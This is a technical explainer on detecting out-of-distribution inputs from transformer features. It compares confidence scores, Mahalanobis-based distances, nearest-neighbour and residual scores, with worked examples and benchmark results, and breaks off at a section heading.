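# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs from the Feature Space of Transformers

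## Unfamiliar inputs and the features a transformer computes

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data, so that a person can check them before anyone relies on the model's output. For example, a hospital archive that forwards scans to analysis software can mistakenly send a kidney patient's scan to a model that outlines lung tumours. The model cannot report that the scan shows the wrong organ. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, gave such a model CT scans of kidney cancer patients, and it outlined a supposed lung tumour in about two thirds of them.

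A transformer, the type of neural network that underlies current language models, turns every input into vectors, which are lists of numbers called features, and computes its answer from them. Inputs unlike the training data sometimes produce unusual vectors, and a detector can measure how unusual they are. Since the model computes the vectors anyway, an engineer can add such a detector, called a post-hoc detector, to a trained model without retraining it.

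### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An in-distribution (ID) input is of the kind the model learned from, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or is of a different kind. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, defines this formally. One distribution is OOD relative to another if, however large a share of its probability we choose (90%, 99%), some region of inputs and labels contains that share and almost none of the other distribution's probability. By this definition, pictures of cars are OOD for a classifier of animals. Hospital data rarely separate so clearly, and researchers usually classify unfamiliar inputs by what has changed.

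Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes only P(X), so the inputs look different but the labels still apply. Semantic shift introduces classes that are missing from the training labels, which changes both P(Y) and P(X). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates both shifts with an automated system. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the system never learned that category, while nightfall is a covariate shift because it changes only how familiar categories look.

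Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues want it to accept such inputs, because a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a classifier that rejects it loses a usable answer. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors should flag it in medicine. Medical training data are often scarce, so a model may well fail on images from a new scanner, and detecting the change can then be more useful than trying to make the model handle it.

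A second division separates near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data (for example, another disease in the same organ), from far-OOD inputs, which barely resemble it (another organ). The exact boundary varies. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) classifies inputs with only a semantic shift as near-OOD, and those that also have an obvious change of style as far-OOD. For ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 very diverse classes, Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two groups by meaning, so they separated them by how poorly existing detectors performed. The finding that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect on ImageNet therefore follows partly from how the groups were defined.

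Medical images can be hard to place in these categories. Suppose a model has learned from MRI scans of the brain to tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition, and someone gives it a CT scan of one of the same patients. The correct label has not changed, so by the definitions above this is covariate shift, as a slightly blurred MRI would be. But CT shows calcium deposits more clearly than MRI does, and the loss of brain tissue less clearly. Both matter for the diagnosis, so part of what the model relies on has changed or is missing. Gutbrod and colleagues counted such CT scans as near-OOD, yet when the training scans were T1-weighted MRI, they counted T2-weighted MRI as ID with a covariate shift. Their criterion is whether the difference is large enough that one should expect unreliable classification.

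Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, had proposed a separate category instead. They compare two inputs to a chest X-ray classifier, a chest CT slice and an X-ray with poor contrast. Both would count as covariate shift, but the model could still classify only the X-ray correctly. They therefore call a change of imaging technique or body area a contextual shift, which covers both the brain CT and the misrouted kidney scan. Gutbrod and colleagues object that this scheme doesn't cover some semantic shifts, such as tissue from another species. Their own rule also has a weakness, because applying it requires predicting how the model will perform, which is roughly what the detector was supposed to show.

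### From patches to a single vector

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors. For text, each vector represents a token, which is a word or piece of a word; for a protein, it can represent one amino acid. For images, the vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches. *OODformer* (Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2021), an early study of this architecture for OOD detection, describes the steps. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches, each with 768 colour values (16 × 16 × 3). A learned matrix converts those values into a vector of fixed length, which also happens to be 768 in the base-size model. The network adds to this a learned vector that encodes the patch's position, because the later steps would otherwise ignore position. It also puts an extra vector called the class token at the front of the sequence, which belongs to no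 patch and will serve as a summary.

These 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base-size model. Each layer has two parts. In the first, self-attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each vector in the sequence. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of all patches, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and gives the patch the weighted sum of all the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√m)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values and m is the length of a key. A patch at one edge of the picture can therefore use information from a patch at the opposite edge in the first layer. A convolutional network, the older standard for images, combines neighbouring pixels first and reaches distant ones only after many layers. The second part is a small network that processes each vector separately. Each part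 adds its result to the vector it started from, so the vectors change step by step through the stack.

Every layer therefore has its own features, and a detector can use any of them. Most detectors need a single vector per input, however. One common way to get it is average pooling, which takes the mean of all the patch vectors. The lung tumour study did this with a Swin transformer, a variant that restricts attention to small windows and merges patches from stage to stage. Another common way is to keep only the class token. Koner and colleagues used the class token from the last layer both for ordinary classification and to measure distance from the training data. The resulting vector, also called an embedding, is a point in a feature space with hundreds of dimensions. The network that produces it is the backbone, and researchers call the backbone frozen if they leave its weights unchanged.

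A vision-language model adds a second network, for text. CLIP, the best-known example, learned from captioned images to place each image's vector close to the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify images without further training, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model scores each class by the similarity between the image's vector and the sentence's. These sentences define the familiar classes, and an input is OOD if it fits none of them. The training data no longer set that boundary, since CLIP's training images probably included many of the things that a test treats as unfamiliar.

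Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP in this mode with a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, both using a base-size vision transformer backbone. CLIP was substantially better at detecting far-OOD images, but neither had a clear advantage on near-OOD images. The comparison covers only two simple scores, the maximum softmax and maximum logit described next, because most existing detectors do not work with CLIP in this mode.

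### Scores from the model's outputs

The obvious place to look for a warning is the model's own confidence. A classifier's last step turns the feature vector into one number per class, the logit f_k(x) for class k and input x. Three detector scores use nothing else:

- The maximum softmax probability is max_k p_k(x), where p_k(x) = exp f_k(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x). This is the probability that the model gives to its chosen class, and a low value marks the input as suspect.
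- The maximum logit is max_k f_k(x). It leaves out the division by the sum, so it keeps the overall size of the logits, and again a low value is suspect.
- The energy is E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T), where the temperature T is a constant, often 1. It combines all the logits into one number, and here a high value is suspect.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the softmax score, and *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 0 and 0 give the same maximum softmax probability, 96.5%, as logits of 10, 6 and 6. The energy, however, falls from −4.04 to −10.04 as the maximum logit rises from 4 to 10. Liu and colleagues relate the two scores, for T = 1, by log max_k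 p_k(x) = E(x) + max_k f_k(x). On familiar inputs the energy tends to be low and the maximum logit high, so the two partly cancel in the softmax score. In an example from the paper, a WideResNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes of everyday objects and animals gave a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

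A model can be highly confident on an unfamiliar input for several reasons. Softmax probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". The exponential function also magnifies small differences between logits, so a class whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about twenty times as probable. Training optimizes the model only to separate the known classes on the training inputs and doesn't penalize large logits on other inputs. According to earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues, confidence can grow arbitrarily high far from the training data.

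Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%. The network was even more confident on real digits, so a random digit still received higher confidence than a random noise image about 90% of the time. Confidence scores can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs even when the scores themselves are too high. Detection is less reliable when the unfamiliar input resembles the training data. A recurrent network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text gave newspaper words higher scores than blog words in only 61% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. In the lung tumour model, the average maximum logit was also lower on kidney scans (1.09) than on lung cancer scans (2.63), but individual lung cancer scans ranged from 0.12 to 4.33.

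The three scores share another limitation. A base-size vision transformer summarizes an image in 768 numbers, which a two-class classifier reduces to two logits. Something unusual in the image can shift the features a long way without changing the logits, if the shift is in a direction that doesn't affect the choice between the two classes.

### How to measure a detector

Any of these scores becomes a detector once someone sets a threshold. Researchers mostly report two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random ID input, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, measures performance at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs as familiar. It is the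 share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better.

FPR95 can improve substantially while AUROC barely changes or even gets worse. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with energy on their WideResNet, the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 51% to 33%, while AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the house numbers dataset, FPR95 fell from 48% to 36%, but AUROC got slightly worse.

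A reader also has to check which class a paper treats as positive. Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so FPR95 has the meaning given above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so FPR95 would literally mean the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Gutbrod and colleagues also treat OOD inputs as positive, but they set their threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that switching the positive class does not change AUROC if one also reverses the sign of the score.

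Neither figure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans are OOD, and a detector has an FPR95 of 25% in the first sense. It accepts 95% of the 980 ID scans and flags the other 49. It also flags 15 of the 20 OOD scans and misses 5. Of the 64 alarms, 15 are therefore real, or 23%. (If the paper had meant the second sense, 25% would mean 245 false alarms and 19 true ones.) Test sets often contain equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, as the lung tumour study's did. With 500 of each, the same detector would raise 375 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 94% would be real.

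For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. This area depends on the mix of ID and OOD inputs, so the result applies to a hospital only if the test had a similar mix. A hospital could also move the threshold to accept 99% of ID scans. False alarms would drop from 49 to about 10, but the detector would miss at least the same 5 OOD scans and probably more. AUROC and FPR95 are not enough to calculate how many more.

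## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

Feature-space scores can detect unusual features that leave the logits unchanged, because they compare an input's feature vector with those of the training inputs. An engineer runs the training data through the trained network once, stores the resulting vectors or a summary of them, and measures how far each new input's vector lies from them. The methods differ in what they store and how they measure distance.

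### Class means and a shared covariance

The simplest method stores the mean vector of each class and measures ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the nearest mean. But features vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same distance can be common in one direction and very rare in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each direction in units of the data's own spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the features of trained image classifiers. The basic method has three steps:

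1. Compute the mean μ_k of the training vectors in each class k.
2. Subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix S from all the differences: S = (1/N) Σ_i (z_i − μ_k(i))(z_i − μ_k(i))ᵀ, where N is the number of training inputs and k(i) is the class of input i.
3. For a new vector z, compute d_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_k) for every class. The smallest of these values is the score, and a high score is suspect.

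Strictly speaking, d_k is a squared distance, although the literature usually just calls it the distance.

Suppose there is one class and two uncorrelated features, with the mean at the origin and variances of 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3²/4 = 2.25, while the point (0, 2) has 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is farther from the mean in Euclidean distance (3 versus 2), but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, while the second is 4 standard deviations away. If the features are correlated, the formula divides squared deviations by variances along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix S, which are perpendicular directions in which the data vary without correlation. The squared distance is then the sum of l_j²/λ_j over all directions j, where l_j is the deviation from the mean in direction j and λ_j is the variance in that direction.

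Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance by linking it to the softmax classifier. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with separate means but the same covariance, then Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The features of a softmax classifier might therefore have this shape, but they don't have to, because other distributions can also lead to softmax probabilities. As a check, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. For a 34-layer ResNet, a convolutional network, this was about as accurate as the original classifier. However, this result mainly shows that the classes are well separated, while a detector depends on how rare large distances are within a class.

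When Lee and colleagues trained the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers, FPR95 fell from 67.5% with the softmax score to 45.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. Two additions reduced it to 3.6%. The first changes the input's pixels slightly to lower its distance, which separated familiar and unfamiliar images further. The second combines the distances from several layers, using weights fitted on validation examples.

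Koner and colleagues brought the method to transformers in 2021 by measuring the distance on the class token of a vision transformer. Their algorithm estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class, which allows the classes to differ in shape but leaves far fewer examples for estimating each matrix. They report an AUROC of 96.1% with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, compared with 78.3% for the best earlier method in their comparison. However, their transformer was pretrained on ImageNet, so the architecture may account for only part of the gain.

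### Subtracting what all classes share

The squared Mahalanobis distance sums contributions from every direction, and most directions may be irrelevant. If the features are Gaussian, each direction contributes 1 on average for a familiar input. A base-size vision transformer has 768 features, so familiar inputs have squared distances of about 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A deviation of 4 standard deviations in one direction contributes only 16 to the sum, which is easy to miss among the ordinary variation.

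Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied a convolutional Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger distances than CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which contributed so much to the total distance that AUROC was only 75%.

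They reproduced the problem in a simulation with 1,024 features, of which only the first differed between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. An unfamiliar input lay about 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in that feature, which added about 64 to its squared distance. But the other features made the squared distances of all inputs vary with a standard deviation of about 45, so the two groups overlapped and AUROC was 83%.

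The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, which ignores the labels, from the class distance d_k(z). This second distance uses the mean μ_0 of all the training data and a covariance matrix S_0 computed around that mean: d_0(z) = (z − μ_0)ᵀ S_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0). The score is the smallest value of d_k(z) − d_0(z) over the classes. Apart from a constant factor and offset, this score compares how probable the vector is under the best-fitting class with how probable it is under a Gaussian fitted to all the data.

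Adding a third feature to the earlier example, with a variance of 1 both within classes and overall, shows what the subtraction does. A deviation of 4 in this feature adds 16 to both terms, so the two contributions cancel in the relative distance. For a feature that separates the classes, they cancel only partly, because its overall variance is larger than its variance within a class. In the simulation, the first feature had a variance of 0.0625 within classes and about 1.06 overall. A value of 3 in that feature adds 64 to an unfamiliar input's class distance but only about 8.5 to its label-free distance. The relative distance separated the two groups perfectly.

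The subtraction can remove useful evidence, since a deviation of 4 in the third feature might be the only sign that an input is unfamiliar. The relative distance therefore suits near-OOD inputs, which tend to differ from the training data in the features that distinguish classes. The label-free distance can also serve as a score by itself, and it is the only one of the three that works without class labels. Ren and colleagues note that it performs well on far-OOD inputs, but its AUROC was only 53%, barely better than guessing, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data.

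Ren and colleagues also tested transformers, both with pretraining alone and after fine-tuning (further training on labeled familiar data). The table gives their AUROC values for a base-size vision transformer (ViT) on images and for BERT, a text transformer that they also trained on DNA. CLINC consists of requests to a virtual assistant, and the genomics task is to detect whether a short DNA sequence comes from an unfamiliar class of bacteria.

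| Model and test (familiar / unfamiliar) | Pretrained only: plain | Pretrained only: relative | Fine-tuned: plain | Fine-tuned: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 84.9% | 89.7% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| BERT, CLINC requests | 75.5% | 92.0% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| BERT, bacterial DNA | 48.5% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 72.0% |

The relative distance helped in every test without fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning it helped only on DNA. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the features that don't distinguish classes, so there is less left to subtract. This doesn't always happen. On DNA, the plain distance reached 77.5% early in fine-tuning and then fell to 55.9%, even though the classifier kept improving. Without out-of-distribution examples to test on, an engineer couldn't tell when to stop fine-tuning.

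*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) instead adjusts the covariance matrix for each test input. With a ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC over four near-OOD tests from 68.8% for the plain distance to 79.8%.

### Nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its mean. Suppose a class of chest X-rays contains frontal and side views, which form two separate clouds. The mean lies in the gap between them, where there are no training examples, but a vector at the mean has a distance of zero and so counts as perfectly typical.

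Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid this assumption by storing the training vectors. They scale every vector to unit length, compute the Euclidean distance from the new input's vector to each stored one, and use the k-th smallest distance as the score. Setting k above 1 prevents a single odd training example from making an unfamiliar input look familiar. The method needs no class labels and no covariance matrix, whose inverse can be numerically unstable.

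Nearest-neighbour distance also estimates density, because a small distance to the k-th neighbour means that many training examples lie close by. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on this distance gives the same decisions as the optimal rule for the estimated densities if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where familiar ones are rare. Near-OOD inputs don't meet that condition, since they gather close to the familiar data. The method also gives every direction the same weight. With enough data, it would still rank (0, 2) as more unusual than (3, 0) in the earlier example, because few training points lie near (0, 2). But in hundreds of dimensions the examples are sparse, and the directions with the largest variance dominate the distances.

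Sun and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption statistically and rejected it for every class. With enough examples, however, such a test rejects the assumption even for small departures from a Gaussian, which may not harm detection. Their comparisons of nearest neighbours with the Mahalanobis distance are more direct evidence of harm. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets was 54.7% with nearest neighbours and 87.4% with the Mahalanobis distance. On a base-size vision transformer, nearest neighbours had the lower FPR95 on all four datasets, for example 39.9% against 70.5% on photographs of textures. Storage need not be a serious obstacle, because a random 1% of the training images worked about as well as all of them on the ResNet-50.

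Skipping the division by length raised FPR95 by 61 percentage points on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls vectors of the same class together. The familiar images had longer vectors than the unfamiliar ones, which also put them farther apart from each other, so an unfamiliar image could be closer to its nearest neighbours than a familiar one was.

### The residual outside the main subspace

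A third kind of score relies on the fact that most of the variation in feature vectors usually lies in a lower-dimensional subspace, so a vector with a large component outside it may come from an out-of-distribution input. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) moves the origin to a point that removes the constant terms from the logits, then finds the subspace from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For a vision transformer with 768 features, it keeps 512 directions. The score is the length of the residual, which is the part of the vector in the other 256 directions.

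In the two-feature example, let the first axis be the main subspace. The point (3, 0) has a residual of 0 and the point (0, 2) has a residual of 2, so the residual ranks them in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. But the point (100, 0) also has a residual of 0, while its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2,500. The residual doesn't require class means or a Gaussian shape, but it assumes that the familiar data lie close to a flat subspace and ignores where a point lies within that subspace.

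Wang and colleagues therefore combine the residual with the logits, in a score called virtual-logit matching, or ViM. They multiply the length of the residual r by a constant α, chosen so that over the training data the result is on average as large as the maximum logit. This number becomes the logit of an additional, imaginary class for unfamiliar inputs. The ViM score is the softmax probability of that class:

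ViM(x) = exp(α‖r‖) / (Σ_i exp f_i(x) + exp(α‖r‖))

This probability ranks inputs in the same order as α‖r‖ + E(x), where E(x) is the energy from the previous section with T = 1. ViM is thus the energy score plus a term for the part of the feature vector that has little effect on the logits.

The two parts work best on different inputs. On BiT, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the residual alone had an AUROC of 97.7% on textures, while the best score based on logits or probabilities reached 86.9%. On iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals, the residual reached only 76.8%, while the best probability score reached 93.0%. These photographs had the smallest residuals of the four OOD datasets, and recognising them requires distinguishing similar species. ViM, which combines the two parts, reached 98.9% on textures, higher than either alone, but its 89.3% on iNaturalist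 was lower than the best probability score. On a vision transformer, ViM's average AUROC was 96.2%, only slightly higher than the Mahalanobis distance's 96.0%.

This last result is hard to reconcile with that of Sun and colleagues. Both groups used a base-size vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested the Mahalanobis distance on textures and iNaturalist photographs. Sun and colleagues report FPR95 values of 70.5% and 17.6%, while Wang and colleagues report 25.2% and 2.1%. Wang and colleagues had removed four texture categories that overlap with ImageNet, but that can't explain the difference on iNaturalist. The method's performance seems to depend heavily on the model's training or implementation, even when the architecture is the same.

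### Vector length and Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why the Mahalanobis distance works well for some models and poorly for others. They compared a Swin transformer (SwinV2-B) with a vision transformer trained with augreg, a carefully selected combination of data augmentation and regularization. Both models had been trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The Swin model classified ImageNet more accurately (87.1% against 84.5%) but was much worse at detection. Its FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance was 58.2% on NINCO, against 31.3% for the other model. NINCO is a set of photographs from which researchers had removed pictures of ImageNet's classes. The distance also performed poorly in Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's study of chest CT.

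Müller and Hein tested the method's two assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share one covariance. If a class is Gaussian in a space with many dimensions, its vectors have nearly equal lengths, close to √(tr(S) + ‖μ_k‖²), where tr(S) is the sum of the variances. For example, with 1,024 features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, almost all lengths fall between 30 and 34. The lengths of the Swin model's vectors varied far more, both within and between classes, and many were extreme. The lengths of the augreg model's vectors varied roughly as expected for Gaussian classes.

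To test the second assumption, they computed how much the variance of a single class differs from the shared variance in a random direction. The average squared relative difference was 0.26 for the Swin model (a typical difference of about 50%), 0.24 for DeiT3, another vision transformer, and 0.05 for the augreg model (about 22%). The models whose features violated the assumptions were also the ones on which the distance worked poorly.

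In the Swin model, long feature vectors had large Mahalanobis distances and short ones had small distances, whether or not the image was familiar. Many unfamiliar images had short vectors, so the detector accepted them. This can happen because a vector close to zero has a squared distance of about μ_kᵀ S⁻¹ μ_k from class k, whatever its direction, and this value is small if classes with long, widely varying vectors inflate S. Müller and Hein confirmed the effect by rescaling the vectors of unfamiliar images. Lengthening the vectors improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

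This also explains some failures on images that should be easy to detect. A plain black image often activates the network only weakly, so its feature vector is short. In a test on 17 kinds of synthetic image, including single-colour images, the detector accepted at least 10% of the images as in-distribution for 10 kinds when it used the Swin model, and for 14 kinds when it used a vision transformer pretrained as part of CLIP.

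The remedy, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, first divides each vector by its length. This projects all vectors onto the unit sphere, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8) and only direction matters. The engineer then estimates the class means and the covariance from the projected training vectors and projects each new vector the same way. The projection brought the Swin features closer to a Gaussian shape and reduced the difference between class variances from 0.26 to 0.12. The number of failed synthetic tests fell to zero for both models.

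Müller and Hein evaluated the method on 44 ImageNet models, including both convolutional networks and transformers. The table shows FPR95 (lower is better). The first column averages over all models and five OOD datasets, and the other two cover only NINCO.

| Score | 44 models, five datasets | Swin (SwinV2-B), NINCO | ViT-B/16 (augreg), NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 48.2% | 56.8% |
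| Energy | 53.0% | 38.3% | 45.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 57.2% | 67.7% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 50.4% | 38.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis with projection | 38.9% | 34.4% | 37.1% |

The projection improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 models. The three exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with augreg, whose vector lengths were already well behaved, and each got worse by less than 3 percentage points on the five-dataset average. The improvements were often much larger, such as a drop from 41.8% to 24.7% on a large Swin model. Projection is therefore a sensible default, and an engineer can check the lengths of the training vectors beforehand to see whether a model is likely to be an exception. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis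 OOD Detection* (2025) replaces the choice with an adjustable setting that controls how much of the variation in length to remove.

These results also qualify the earlier case for nearest neighbours. Sun and colleagues attributed the advantage of nearest neighbours to dropping the Gaussian assumption, but their method also divides each feature vector by its length. When Müller and Hein added this step to the Mahalanobis distance, it beat nearest neighbours on all 44 ImageNet models. Even without the step, the Mahalanobis distance did better on average. Müller and Hein also found that familiar images don't always have longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, so Sun and colleagues' explanation of why length matters doesn't hold for every model.

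Difficult near-OOD images remain a problem. One of the five datasets, SSB-hard, contains classes chosen to resemble those of ImageNet. On the Swin model, the projection reduced FPR95 on SSB-hard from 81.4% to 62.0%, but the energy score, which does not use the features directly, achieved 47.8%.

### Estimating the covariance from few examples

Wang and colleagues estimated their covariance matrix from 200,000 images, and Müller and Hein used more than a million, but a hospital may have only a few hundred scans. The covariance matrix of 768 features contains 295,296 separate numbers, and it has no inverse when there are fewer training inputs than features. Suppose there are 300 scans in two classes. The scans' differences from their class means span at most 298 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining 470 or more directions, so the Mahalanobis formula would divide by zero.

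Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class makes this worse. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so with 768 features, none of the class matrices in Koner and colleagues' algorithm would have an inverse. A shared matrix is estimated from all 50,000 training images. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the difficulty of estimating correlations in many dimensions as a weakness of the relative distance, which requires two covariance matrices.

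*Igeood* (2022) describes the pseudo-inverse as the usual substitute when the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis method cannot be inverted. The pseudo-inverse inverts the matrix only in the directions with some variance, so the score ignores any deviation in the other directions. An unfamiliar input may well deviate there, and the residual score measures that kind of deviation.

Having somewhat more examples than features doesn't solve the problem either. With 768 Gaussian features and a single class with twice as many training inputs, the covariance matrix has an inverse, but it fits the training inputs too closely. Their average squared distance is exactly 768, while new inputs of the same kind average about twice that. A threshold set on the training inputs would therefore reject almost all of these new inputs. The threshold has to be set on familiar inputs that weren't used to estimate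 the means and the covariance.

The standard remedy for a poorly estimated covariance matrix S is shrinkage, which mixes S with a simpler matrix that has the same variance in every direction: (1 − ρ)S + ρvI. The number v is the average of the estimated variances, I is the identity matrix and ρ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the estimated variances in three directions are 4, 0.25 and 0, so v is about 1.42. With ρ = 0.1, shrinkage changes them to about 3.74, 0.37 and 0.14. The squared distance from the origin then goes from 2.25 to 2.4 for the point (3, 0, 0) and from 16 to 10.9 for (0, 2, 0). For (0, 0, 1), where the original formula would divide by zero, it is 7.1.

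A larger ρ makes the distance more stable but less sensitive to the shape of the data, and at ρ = 1 the distance is a rescaled Euclidean distance. An engineer can choose ρ without any unfamiliar examples by picking the value that makes held-out familiar inputs most probable under the fitted Gaussian.

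## Which feature-space shapes make distance informative

Besides vector length, researchers have studied how the overall shape of the features affects the Mahalanobis distance. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in classifiers that sort requests to a virtual assistant by intent, such as asking for the weather. An OOD request matches none of the intents in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text transformer, on the CLINC requests, which cover 150 intents. Its FPR95 was 12.5% with the softmax score and 7.3% with the Mahalanobis distance. For a convolutional network, the distance was slightly worse than softmax (27.8% against 24.4%).

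The fine-tuned transformer mapped the requests for each intent to a tight cluster, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between a request's vector and its cluster mean. The 150 cluster means span at most 149 directions around their common mean, far fewer than the number of features. Familiar requests stay close to these means, so they lie near a low-dimensional subspace, and an OOD request can stand out in the remaining directions.

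To check this, Podolskiy and colleagues split the squared distance into one term l_j²/λ_j per direction and sorted the directions by decreasing variance. For OOD requests, the terms after the 150th varied more than the earlier ones. This pattern didn't appear for familiar requests, or in the features of the convolutional network or of RoBERTa before fine-tuning. Leaving the highest-variance directions out of the sum made little difference to detection, while Euclidean distance, which those directions dominate, did much worse.

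They also noticed that the transformer's cluster means were nearly at right angles to each other, with an average cosine of 0, compared with 0.35 for the convolutional network. This difference may not matter, because cluster means have a positive average cosine if they share an offset from the origin. The Mahalanobis distance ignores this offset because it uses only differences from the means.

The detector missed some OOD requests. For example, it accepted "read my friend's text message" because one known intent was sending a text message. Such a request probably lies close to a familiar cluster in every direction.

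### Describing the shape of a cloud of features

Researchers use several measures to compare the shapes of feature clouds:

- The covariance spectrum is the list of variances λ_1, λ_2, … along the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, from largest to smallest. A ball has equal variances in all directions, while a pancake has two large ones and a small one. The spectral slope s is the slope of the straight line that best fits log λ_i against i. With 768 features exactly on such a line, a slope of −0.005 makes the last variance about 1/46 of the first, and a slope of −0.01 makes it about 1/2,100.
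- Within-class scatter is the covariance of the vectors around their own class means, which is the matrix S from the previous section. Between-class scatter is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, weighted by class size. The two add up to the covariance of all the data. Small swarms of bees that are far apart have little within-class scatter and a lot of between-class scatter.
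- Local intrinsic dimension, m, is the number of directions in which a point's close neighbours spread. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube has a local dimension of 2, although its points vary in three directions overall.
- The spread of vector lengths describes how much the distance from the origin varies. If all vectors have the same length, they lie on a sphere. If the lengths vary a lot, each class can stretch into a streak pointing away from the origin.
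- Neural collapse is a state in which each class shrinks to a single point and the points are evenly spaced, like the corners of a triangle for three classes.

The distances r_1, …, r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours give an estimate of the local dimension, m = −1 / ((1/k) Σ_j log(r_j/r_k)). If the neighbours are evenly spread, doubling the radius around the point doubles their number on a line and quadruples it on a sheet. In higher dimensions, a larger share of the neighbours therefore lies near the outer edge, where the logarithms are closer to zero. With many neighbours, the average logarithm is about −1 on a line and −1/2 on a sheet, which gives estimates of about 1 and 2.

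### Which directions carry the signal

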